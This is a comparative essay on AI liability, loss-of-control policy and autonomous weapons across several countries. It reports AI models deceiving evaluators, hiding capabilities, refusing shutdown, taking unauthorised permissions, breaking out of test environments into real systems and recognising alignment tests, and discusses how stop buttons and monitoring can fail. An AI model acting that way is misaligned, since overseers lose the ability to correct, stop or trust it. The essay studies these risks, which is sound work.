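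China has the most recent rules. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the Opinions on AI disputes, 24 articles of guidance for judges. The court said in its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), that China still had no dedicated AI law. Under Article 3, a victim must show fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed and whether preventing the harm was technically possible. Sun Haoliang, a law professor, writes in *规则转译* (2026) that this should keep excessive liability from discouraging innovation.

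Physical products such as self-driving cars come under product liability instead. Chinese law makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defect even if the producer wasn't at fault, but the victim must prove the defect. According to Sun, judges should consider how far the product learns by itself and how much control the user has. If a robot learns a dangerous gallop that nobody programmed, judges could treat the gallop as a defect in the robot's learning, but the Opinions don't require them to.

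When generative AI harms someone's reputation or privacy, the provider becomes liable if the victim notifies it and it fails to act promptly, as China Youth Daily explains in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). In copyright cases, companies can't escape liability by pointing out that an AI produced the material. Their liability must match their capacity to control the system and their duty of care. This is close to Matthias's principle, except that partial control brings partial liability instead of none.

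### Can the machine itself be liable?

The law treats a company as a person, so it can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit. Legal personality for AI would give software a similar status. UNESCO's Recommendation, which all six governments accepted, says that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". The Recommendation isn't binding, and the national texts are less explicit.

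Clause 3.2 of Russia's code recognises only individuals and legal entities as responsible, and the Emirati guidance places accountability outside the system. Both rule out blaming the machine, but neither addresses whether it could have legal rights, such as owning money. The Indian Guidelines don't address this either. Indian courts have long treated Hindu deities as legal persons who can own temple land, so Indian law can in principle extend legal personality to something that is not human. Brazil's bill assigns duties and liability only to natural and legal persons. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia, but this was a publicity gesture at an investment conference, and the later Principles don't mention such a status. None of the six countries has a statute that expressly denies AI legal personality.

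The clearest national ruling comes from a Chinese court. In 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, as Sixth Tone reports. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot there for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service. The court held that AI lacks the capacity for civil rights and so cannot make a legally binding promise. The promise did not bind the company either, because the chatbot could not act as its agent or representative, according to Gowling WLG. The court also declined to treat the chatbot as a product, so the strict rules for defects didn't apply (Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026). Liang lost, and neither side appealed.

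Denying the machine legal personality helped the company here. If an employee at an enquiry desk had made the same promise, Liang could at least have argued that the employee spoke for the company. "Humans are ultimately responsible" does not mean that a human is liable for everything a machine tells people. The result is reasonable for a promise as odd as this one, but less so when an airline's chatbot quotes the wrong refund rules to a passenger who relies on them. But *技术不是“免责牌”* (People's Court Daily, 2026) mentions another Chinese case, in which the court held a provider liable after its system invented a criminal accusation.

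*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that the law should not rule out making an AI itself, or something connected with it, accountable, because some agents may operate with no owner whom anyone can find. For example, if an agent trades on its own account and holds money in a digital wallet, a court might be able to order payment from the wallet. Courts can similarly seize a ship when its owner is out of reach.

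Giving an AI agent legal personality works only if the agent has money to compensate victims. If it has none, its developer could use that personality as a shield against claims, much as fraudsters use shell companies. Zhang, Tie and Zhou (2025), writing about self-driving cars in a Chinese academic journal, conclude that present-day AI cannot be a legal subject and propose requiring producers to carry insurance. Insurance achieves most of what legal personality would, because it provides a fund to compensate victims, and it leaves a company to sue if the fund runs out.

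### A delivery vehicle hits a pedestrian

Suppose a logistics company buys a driverless delivery vehicle from a robotics firm. The vehicle fails to recognise a schoolteacher under a large umbrella, knocks her down at a crossing and breaks her hip. It had passed every test, and an employee remotely monitoring ten such vehicles received an alert only one second before the collision. The comparison assumes that the vehicle was on the road lawfully and counts as a motor vehicle, which is not always clear for small delivery robots.

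In Russia the logistics company would almost certainly have to pay, with its insurer paying whatever the policy covers. Article 1079 of the Civil Code makes the owner of a "source of increased danger", such as a vehicle, liable without fault, so the teacher has to prove only that the vehicle injured her. The company is not liable if it proves force majeure or that she intended the harm, and it pays less if she was grossly negligent. Suing the robotics firm would be harder, because the Code's strict liability rule for defective goods applies only to goods bought for consumer purposes.

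In China the vehicle's compulsory insurer pays first. Judges then apply the ordinary traffic rules to divide liability between the pedestrian and the vehicle's side, and decide who on that side finally bears the cost, according to a commentary by the Supreme People's Court's research office quoted in Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026). If the teacher did nothing wrong, the logistics company would probably owe the rest. She could also sue the robotics firm, but she would have to show that failing to recognise a person under an umbrella was a defect. Judges can order whoever holds the vehicle's data to hand over the records she needs.

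India has a quick but limited remedy. Under section 164 of the Motor Vehicles Act, the owner or its insurer pays 250,000 rupees for a serious injury, and the teacher doesn't have to prove negligence. To get more, such as a year of lost salary, she would normally have to prove negligence before a tribunal. The responsibility gap arises here because the company can reply that it bought a tested vehicle and had someone watching it. Graded liability might help her by specifying how much care each company owed, but it could hurt her if both companies had taken that care.

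Brazilian law gives an injured bystander more protection. The Civil Code imposes liability without fault on anyone whose normal activity creates risks for others, and the consumer code protects bystanders injured by a defective product or service. Pacheco's version of Bill 2338 would have reached the same result more directly by listing autonomous vehicles as high-risk. The Senate's version would keep the present rules and make it easier to shift the burden of proof onto the companies.

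| Country | Likely payer | What the teacher must prove | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Logistics company or its insurer | The vehicle injured her | Whether the company can recover the money from the robotics firm |
| China | Insurer, then logistics company | The accident and her losses; a defect if she sues the robotics firm | Whether the failure to recognise her was a defect |
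| India | Logistics company or its insurer | Serious injury for the fixed sum; negligence for more | Whose negligence it was |
| Brazil | Logistics company, possibly also the robotics firm | The accident and her losses; a defective product or service under the consumer code | How the companies divide the cost |

None of these claims depends on an AI ethics code. Lawmakers stopped requiring proof of fault for many road accidents long before vehicles could drive themselves, because injured pedestrians often couldn't provide it. Matthias's gap is therefore narrowest for heavy machines that can kill, though one might expect the opposite. It is wider for software that causes harm through words and decisions, such as a chatbot that invents a campus, because the victim more often has to show that someone was careless.

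### Blaming the nearest human

The employee with ten vehicles on her screen has reason to worry that she will be blamed if one of them fails. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls people in her position "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame and protect the company and its technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. Rules on human supervision can make this worse, because a company that must have a person watching the system also has a person to accuse when it fails, even if she had one second to react.

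The driver-assistance systems now common in China require the driver to supervise the car throughout. *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026), by Liu of National Business Daily, describes a number of crashes in which the system switched itself off about a second before impact, so the driver was formally in control.

The Supreme People's Court has partly corrected this. If a defect in the car and a driver's mistake together cause an accident, victims can claim against the driver and the manufacturer or seller in the same case. Each pays according to its share, or equally if the court can't determine the shares. The court can also demand the car's event records, which should show how much warning the driver had. Buyers can sue if a company's advertising exaggerated what the car could do by itself. According to Yicai, the court stresses in its commentary that victims gain most when the driver is poor and the insurance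 falls short.

Operators sometimes deserve the blame they receive. In September 2025 a drunk man surnamed Wang switched on his car's driver assistance, used an illegal accessory to fool its monitoring system and fell asleep in the passenger seat. The car drove for twenty minutes and then stopped. Wang received a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case, which sets a common standard for courts across the country, and confirmed that drivers stay liable even after leaving the driver's seat (Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems*, 2026). Wang could easily have prevented the danger by not taking the car out, whereas the employee could not have stopped the delivery vehicle.

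In all four countries an employer generally pays for harm its staff cause at work, so the teacher would sue the company. The employee's bigger risk is losing her job or being prosecuted, and the ethics codes offer her little protection. Clause 2.2 of Russia's code comes closest, because an employee with one second to act had hardly any "real impact" on the damage. Bill 2338 as introduced would help indirectly by requiring companies to enable supervisors to interrupt a high-risk system, and a company that made one person watch ten vehicles might be in breach.

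It would be better to name the responsible party before anything goes wrong. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots, points to the British Automated Vehicles Act, which requires each self-driving vehicle to have an authorised entity that answers for how it drives. China may take a similar step. A draft traffic law that the government submitted to the legislature on 25 August 2026 has a new chapter on autonomous vehicles. Under the draft, if a vehicle breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the authorities would deal with its manufacturer or importer (Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving*, 2026). The rule covers penalties for traffic offences and leaves compensation to existing rules.

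The draft might not protect everyone near the vehicle. Zhang Li, the dean of a law school in Beijing, told Yicai that people inside a driverless car might still have some duty to supervise it, although he expects practice to settle this. If courts develop such a duty, much will depend on whether they consider what the person could have done in the time available. A passenger deserves some blame for ignoring a warning light for ten minutes, but not for failing to find the stop button in one second.

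## AI that humans might lose control of

The employee who monitors ten delivery vehicles can stop any of them if she has time. She would lose control of a vehicle that kept driving after she pressed the stop button, or whose behaviour she couldn't understand well enough to correct. Liability law would be little help then, because it settles who pays for harm but can't stop a machine that no longer responds to anybody.

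Most of the worry is about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and possible successors that match or exceed human ability across most tasks. People may be unable to check such a system's work, or the system may keep working after they tell it to stop. It may also help build its own successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

In recursive self-improvement, a laboratory uses its model to help design and train the next one. The new model is better at that work, so the model after it arrives sooner. If the first round takes twelve months and each new model doubles the speed of research, five rounds take a little over 23 months instead of 60. But improvements may also become harder to find. If each takes twice as much work as the last, the two effects cancel out and every round still takes twelve months.

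Some Chinese companies are openly aiming for self-improving models. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

### Russia: "strong" AI under the state

Russia's code addressed the subject in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Clause 2.9 of the *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (an AIS is an AI system). The two sentences under the heading discuss "strong" AI and don't mention self-improvement, presumably because the drafters expected self-improvement to lead to strong AI. The text therefore doesn't cover a self-improving program with narrow abilities, such as one that keeps rewriting its own code to design better computer chips and can do nothing else.

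The first sentence encourages AI Actors to collaborate in identifying and verifying ways of creating strong AI, and in preventing the threats it may carry. "Encouraged" is about the weakest verb in the code. The collaboration could also spread knowledge of how to build strong AI. For example, if a bank's research team learned of a promising method and shared it with the other signatories to check, it would be teaching them the method as well as warning them.

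The two English editions differ in the second sentence. In the earlier edition, "the use of 'strong' AI technologies" should be under the control of the state. In the later *AI Ethics Code*, the state should control "the issues concerning the use" of "general" AI. Controlling the use of a system suggests permits, inspections or a state operator, while a ministry could claim to control the issues by publishing a policy. The later edition also has developers verify information about ways of building such systems rather than the methods themselves. The later edition is probably the closer translation, so the difference may not reflect a change of policy.

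"General" is a riskier word than "strong", however, because companies now sell ordinary chatbots as general-purpose AI, and a foreign signatory could take the clause to cover them. A university with a chatbot on its website would then be using technology that belongs under state control.

Neither edition commits the state to anything definite. Companies and other organisations that join the code accept that the state should have control, but the clause doesn't require any ministry to build up expertise, inspect laboratories or prepare for an emergency. It also covers only use, although self-improvement would take place during development, possibly months before a product existed. Legal authority over a system also doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it, because engineers may already have tried and failed to switch it off by the time a minister orders them to.

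### China: from a research topic to a present fault

The last of China's eight Governance Principles of 2019 called for continued research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, without describing any. The 2021 Norms included a firm clause on human control but did not explain how a system might escape it. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, so it picked statements that support its case.

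On 9 September 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), drawn up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first. Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

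Version 2.0 was also more practical. An appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a "human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", the Framework suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Circuit breakers halt a system automatically, while one-click control presumably lets a person stop it or take it over with a single command.

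These measures are non-binding guidance in a document that covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer point out that China's binding AI rules have so far been aimed mainly at controlling politically sensitive content. But they expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that one reason for the yearly updates is to preserve the Cyberspace Administration's influence over AI policy, though the agency could also be worried about the risks.

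At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, official English text). He said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", but did not describe what loss of control would look like. He also called for more open-source AI and faster adoption across industry.

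Regulators soon adopted Xi's language. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced version 3.0 of the Framework on 14 September, two months after the speech. The Framework's principle on loss of control repeats Xi's sentence about monitoring and emergency response almost word for word. The preface also includes a promise to look for answers to four "questions of the times". These are evidently the four questions Xi asked in Shanghai, the first of which was how to get along with thinking machines.

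TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the current edition, treats part of the danger as already present. Its preface says that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend as models optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that whether the speed and direction of this will exceed what humans can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". The framework now lists behaviour that departs from expectations among the ordinary faults of models, alongside invented facts. Its examples are models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their capabilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed note cites industry reports of models that kept working after users had told them to shut down. The framework still lists the complete escape of AI from human control as a possible later consequence.

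In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, went further, warning of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might pursue aims that conflict with human expectations and so endanger humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, one of the two analysts of version 2.0, considers this the most forceful statement about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some in China also read the Chinese term more loosely, as "intelligence burst", which is much less alarming.

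### India, the Gulf and Brazil

India's 2025 committee recommends that the government require human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control, especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure. The committee seems to have had in mind accidents like one in which software that balances a power grid responds badly to a storm and cuts off a city's hospitals before an operator understands what it is doing. A human supervisor could prevent such an outage, or at least shorten it. The recommendation would help less with a model that improves itself in a research laboratory, because no infrastructure is involved until much later.

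The Indian body whose work is closest to this subject is the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025. It works through a network of universities and other research bodies. Under the Guidelines, it tests systems, studies risks and advises regulators, but it cannot order a company to stop anything. If its testers found that a model ignored shutdown commands, they would have to persuade a regulator with authority over that use to act, and a model used for many purposes might have several such regulators or none.

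Dubai's 2019 principles include a commitment to plan for a future of increasingly intelligent AI systems. Under this commitment, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence should serve humanity as a whole if anyone develops them. People who work on recursively self-improving AI should disclose it, and it should be tightly monitored and controlled. This goes further than Russia's clause 2.9, because it applies to development as well as use and makes secrecy a breach of the principle. But the principles don't name an authority to receive the disclosure. The Saudi Principles of 2023 have no equivalent commitment. They classify systems by the risk of their use, so a very capable model with a harmless purpose could be classed as low risk.

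In Brazil, the Senate's version of Bill 2338 sets special duties for developers of general-purpose and generative AI with "systemic risk". Before putting such a system on the market, they would have to test it for reasonably foreseeable risks and document those they could not remove. This version defines systemic risk in terms of significant harm to individual and social rights, which fits a model that spreads false stories during an election better than one that escapes its developer's control. But the duty to test covers any reasonably foreseeable risk, and after the incidents of 2026 a developer could hardly argue that a model going beyond its limits was unforeseeable.

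| Text | What it covers | What it calls for | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, clause 2.9, 2021 | "Strong" AI | Cooperation against threats; state control of its use | AI Actors and "the state" |
| Russia, clause 2.9, later edition | "General" AI | Cooperation against threats; state control of "issues concerning the use" | AI Actors and "the state" |
| China, Principles of 2019 | More advanced future AI | Continued research into its risks | Not specified |
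| China, Framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence; AI that seeks power | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, one-click control | Mainly standards bodies, ministries and developers |
| China, Framework 3.0 | The same long-term danger, and agents that already misbehave | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Mainly standards bodies, ministries and developers |
| India, Guidelines of 2025 | Loss of control, especially in critical infrastructure | Human oversight and other safeguards | The government |
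| Dubai, principles of 2019 | Superintelligence and self-improving AI | Planning, disclosure, tight monitoring | Not specified |
| Brazil, Senate's version of the bill | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Tests and documentation before release | Developers |

Brazil's is the only text in the table that would become law, and it is also the one least concerned with AI escaping control.

### What a stop button can reach

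China's "one-click control" is the most concrete safeguard in these texts. For example, a container port in Ningbo that uses an agent to direct its cranes and lorries might have a red button in the control room that shuts the agent down.

A stop button helps only if somebody sees a reason to press it. If an AI agent running a port's cranes sends chemicals to the wrong yard, a supervisor may notice within minutes. If it reports safety inspections that never took place, weeks may go by before anyone notices. The supervisor also has to be willing to stop the agent, which leaves forty cranes idle, and she will have to explain the cost if the alarm turns out to be false. The port then needs people who can still direct cranes by radio, just as a hospital needs paper forms if it wants to be able to switch off its triage software.

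Finally, the button has to work on every copy of the system that matters. The port can shut down the agent it runs, but not a copy of the same model running on a computer in another country. This is particularly difficult for China, because many of its leading developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users may remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open models, and that nobody can repair all the copies at once.

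Openness also has safety advantages, and the drafters criticise closed models too, because outsiders can't easily audit them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. The Straits Times reports that more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the job.

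A one-click control therefore suits a service that one company runs on its own computers. For an open model, someone else has to hold the equivalent control, such as the data centre that rents out the chips or the bank that handles the payments. A Chinese regulator can give orders to data centres and banks in China, but most people who download the model may live elsewhere.

### Are hard limits enough?

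While Americans argue over whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, Chinese policymakers largely see it as "a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Their confidence rests on the sensible engineering argument that people control what an AI agent depends on. An agent needs computing time, which its operator can limit, and permission to open files or make payments, which its operator can refuse. If it misbehaves anyway, the operator can shut it down. None of these controls requires the agent to have good intentions or to understand its instructions.

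Chinese standards work follows the same approach. TC260's report on agents lists "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints" and "system intervention mechanisms" among its measures. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, takes these as a sign of some concern about loss of control, though the report mostly deals with nearer problems such as data leaks. Issue #24 of the newsletter reports that a major think tank with ties to the state accepts that artificial general intelligence could bring a loss of control, but ranks it a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely in the near term.

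Several of China's best-known scientists are less confident. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. Yi Zeng, who directs a centre on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in April 2026 that there was neither scientific evidence nor "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough". MIRI quotes both. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control.

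Yao's point about deception is the most damaging to the case for hard limits. Operators widen a system's quotas and permissions when it does well. If a model can hide its abilities or misreport its work, its operator may follow every procedure and still grant it too much, without the model breaching a limit.

Commercial pressure also reduces human control, even if nobody is deceived. Two delivery firms may start by requiring a person to approve every change of route. The first to drop the requirement delivers faster, and the second will probably drop it too.

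Zeng has also compared the gap between superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and ants. The comparison illustrates a difference in ability but proves little about danger. People harm ants mostly by pursuing their own aims without noticing them, and the two sides dispute, among other things, whether an AI system would have aims of that kind. Engineers also have some influence over the systems they train, whereas ants had none over how humans developed. Zeng's remark of April 2026 is stronger because it concerns the state of the science, and other researchers seem to share that assessment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose steering committee includes Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, still lists assessing the risk of losing control among the problems that need research.

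The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. The think tank's ranking concerns the near term, and Zeng was talking about superintelligence. Someone could accept that quotas will constrain the port's agent and still doubt that they would constrain a system better than its operators at finding mistakes in the quotas. But priorities shouldn't depend on likelihood alone. People insure their houses against fire, though few expect one this year, because the loss would be so large. If the possible loss includes human survival, as the journal *Qiushi* now accepts, a low probability is not enough to justify a low rank. Priorities should also reflect how long preparation would take, since research that may need decades has to start before the danger is near.

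### The incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several. Between July and September Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation and had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in these cases.

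The danger extends beyond American companies and their methods, because Chinese models have similar problems. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents based on Chinese models have also learnt to deceive, evade restrictions and conceal failure.

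A defender of hard limits can answer that in Anthropic's four cases people had left a connection open by mistake, and that more careful engineering would have produced limits that held. This is a good answer for any single test but a weaker one for a whole economy, because people will keep making mistakes. If operators misconfigure one agent in a thousand, a country with a million agents has a thousand with access that nobody meant to give them. What happens then depends on how the agents behave, and in Anthropic's tests the models carried on.

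The incidents don't show that AI has escaped human control in the sense that worries Zeng. A report listed in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* divides loss of control into three grades by how severe it is and how long it lasts: deviation, bounded loss of control, and strict loss of control, in which people would not get control back. The 2026 cases probably belong near the lower end. The systems did things their developers had not intended and affected other companies, but people discovered what had happened and could still stop the models.

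In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The finding doesn't establish that the model behaves worse when nobody is testing it, but if a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour reveals little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

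This matters for Yao's argument because operators rely on such tests when they decide how much access to give. A quota on computing time works equally well whether or not a model recognises a test, but a decision to double the quota after a good result is less sound if the model recognised the test. Hard limits are therefore probably enough for an agent such as the port's, provided someone enforces them from outside the agent and checks the settings. The evidence from 2026 is little reassurance for more capable systems, because the methods for finding out when limits need tightening are becoming less reliable.

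Chinese evaluators have also started to test for these problems. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Its testers will face the same difficulty as the British ones if Chinese models also learn to recognise when they are being tested.

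### Control without a slowdown

Beijing accepts the danger but does not support slowing AI down. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and regards calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The article in *Qiushi* doesn't call for a slowdown either, and version 3.0 of the Framework makes promoting innovation the first priority.

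Zheng (2026) gives the most careful defence of this position in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary in the Chinese business daily Yicai. Zheng distinguishes between fact, risk and policy. It is a fact that models have left their test environments, but whether they would do so in ordinary use, and with how much damage, is a judgement about risk. A pause is one of several possible policies, and Zheng argues that a few incidents under test conditions do not justify halting all research and use. Zheng adds that delay would postpone or prevent treatments and productivity gains.

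Zheng finds it odd that the American companies issuing the warnings keep building more powerful models, and doesn't rule out that talk of safety helps them compete. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that slowed everyone would protect whoever was ahead. But it doesn't affect whether the incidents took place, and Zheng accepts that they did. Version 3.0 also treats them as real and uses similar industry reports as evidence.

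Chinese officials also fear that foreign states will use AI against China, which is a separate concern from humans losing control of it. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. If a foreign intelligence service used such a model to attack a Chinese power grid, the service would have full control of the model, and one-click control in American hands would not help the grid's operators. A government that fears such attacks wants strong models of its own, while one that fears losing control of its models has a reason to build them more slowly. China has both fears, but the fear of foreign attack has so far had more influence on how fast it builds.

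Zheng's three-part distinction does not specify how much evidence would be enough to change the policy. An incident outside a test might be enough, or a model that nobody could shut down for a day. Neither Xi's speech nor Russia's clause 2.9 specifies a level of ability or a kind of accident at which developers should stop.

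## Autonomous weapons and the military exemption

A government that fears foreign attack has a reason not to promise human control of every weapon it builds. The national ethics codes mostly avoid the subject of human control over weapons. They either exclude the armed forces or come from bodies with no authority over them. The governments have instead stated their views on weapons mainly at United Nations arms talks in Geneva.

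An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone is autonomous if a soldier sends it out to look for tanks and it chooses one and dives into it. If a pilot picks out a tank and fires a guided missile at it, the missile isn't autonomous, because the pilot chose the target. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), people still control, very remotely, the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. But activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts.

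### Where the codes stop

Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* limits its recommendations to systems "used exclusively for civil (not military) purposes", so a signatory that designs an attack drone for the army does not breach it. Clause 2.4 would otherwise appear to ban autonomous weapons. It says AI Actors should not allow the use of AI "for the purpose of causing harm to human life", and it calls any application of a system capable of purposefully causing such harm unacceptable at every stage, from design and testing to operation.

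The word "exclusively" widens the exemption. If a firm sells the same image-recognition software to supermarkets for counting stock and to the army for finding vehicles, the software is not exclusively civil, so on a literal reading none of the code applies to it, even in the supermarket. The drafters more likely meant to exempt only the army's use. Clause 2.4 still applies outside the armed forces, so a signatory that built an armed robot for a private security company would go against the code. It is less clear whether the code would cover an armed robot built for Russia's National Guard, which has both police duties and military ranks.

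China's Norms contain no military exemption, so their requirement that AI always be under human control, read literally, covers weapons. But the expert committee that wrote them belongs to the science ministry and cannot give orders to the People's Liberation Army, which answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. China also addresses AI ethics and military AI separately at the international level. In a position paper on AI ethics, China (2022) asked governments to require researchers to keep AI "always under the control of humans". It had published a paper on military uses a year earlier.

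India's Guidelines have no military exemption either, and the electronics ministry, like China's science ministry, has no authority over the armed forces. The Indian armed forces have their own framework, Evaluating Trustworthy AI, which the Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, launched in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy, but not human control. A drone that chose its own targets could satisfy all five if it did so reliably and its makers could explain how.

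In the Gulf, Dubai's 2019 principles call on nations to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and to control such weapons tightly. The agency that wrote them runs the city's digital services and has no authority over the federal armed forces. The Saudi Principles and the UAE Charter have no military exemption, but neither gives commanders any specific duties.

The Senate's version of Brazil's Bill 2338 lists autonomous weapons among the forbidden uses of AI, but the law would not apply to systems developed and used solely for national defence. The ban would therefore not cover the army, the most likely buyer. It would still stop a police force from using a drone that shoots by itself, or a landowner from installing an armed sentry robot. It is less clear whether the ban would cover exports. A Brazilian company making such a weapon for a foreign army could argue that its product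 serves national defence, and a prosecutor could reply that the exemption covers only Brazil's own defence.

### What "meaningful human control" means

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Much of their argument about autonomous weapons concerns the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013.

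*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, defines human control as a requirement that people keep sufficient oversight, judgment and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, particularly choosing and attacking targets. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as "sufficient".

Sufficient control could mean approving each target, or only setting limits beforehand on what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Suppose a soldier sends a tank-hunting drone over one square kilometre of empty desert for ten minutes. Nobody approves the strike, but the soldier knows roughly what the drone will find. If the soldier instead sends it over a hundred square kilometres of villages for six hours, a school bus or an ambulance may appear after launch. The soldier has much less control over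 the second flight, even though the drone and its software are the same.

According to Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, most supporters of one want to prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, as well as weapons that target people. They would allow other autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control. Such a treaty could permit the desert flight but forbid the one over the villages.

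The United States has long preferred "human judgment" to "human control". Judgment is the weaker requirement, because a commander can exercise it when ordering an attack without being able to intervene afterwards. The draft under discussion in Geneva in March 2026 used both terms, in the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reported. Including both was probably the only way to keep every government in the negotiations, and "context appropriate" gives each army wide discretion. Acheson and Pytlak (2022), in *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability*, found governments converging on many aspects of human control but still divided over whether the rules should be legally binding.

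### Russia: existing law is enough

Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons more openly than any of the other five governments. Its delegate said at the UN in November 2024 that international law, including the laws of war, already applies to these weapons in full and "does not need to be modernized or adapted" (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). Russia also opposes "artificial prohibitions" and deadlines, and believes that autonomous weapons can be much more effective than human operators and can reduce errors.

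Russia accepts human control of autonomous weapons as a practice, but wants each state to choose its own methods. A 2022 Russian working paper, covered in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a survey by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), accepts that people should be able to intervene and switch such a weapon off. It also accepts limits on targets, time and area as ways of controlling the weapon. But Russia has argued that "meaningful human control" has no basis in law and only politicises the talks. Under Russia's approach, an army could change its methods in the middle of a war, and no other government could call the change a breach.

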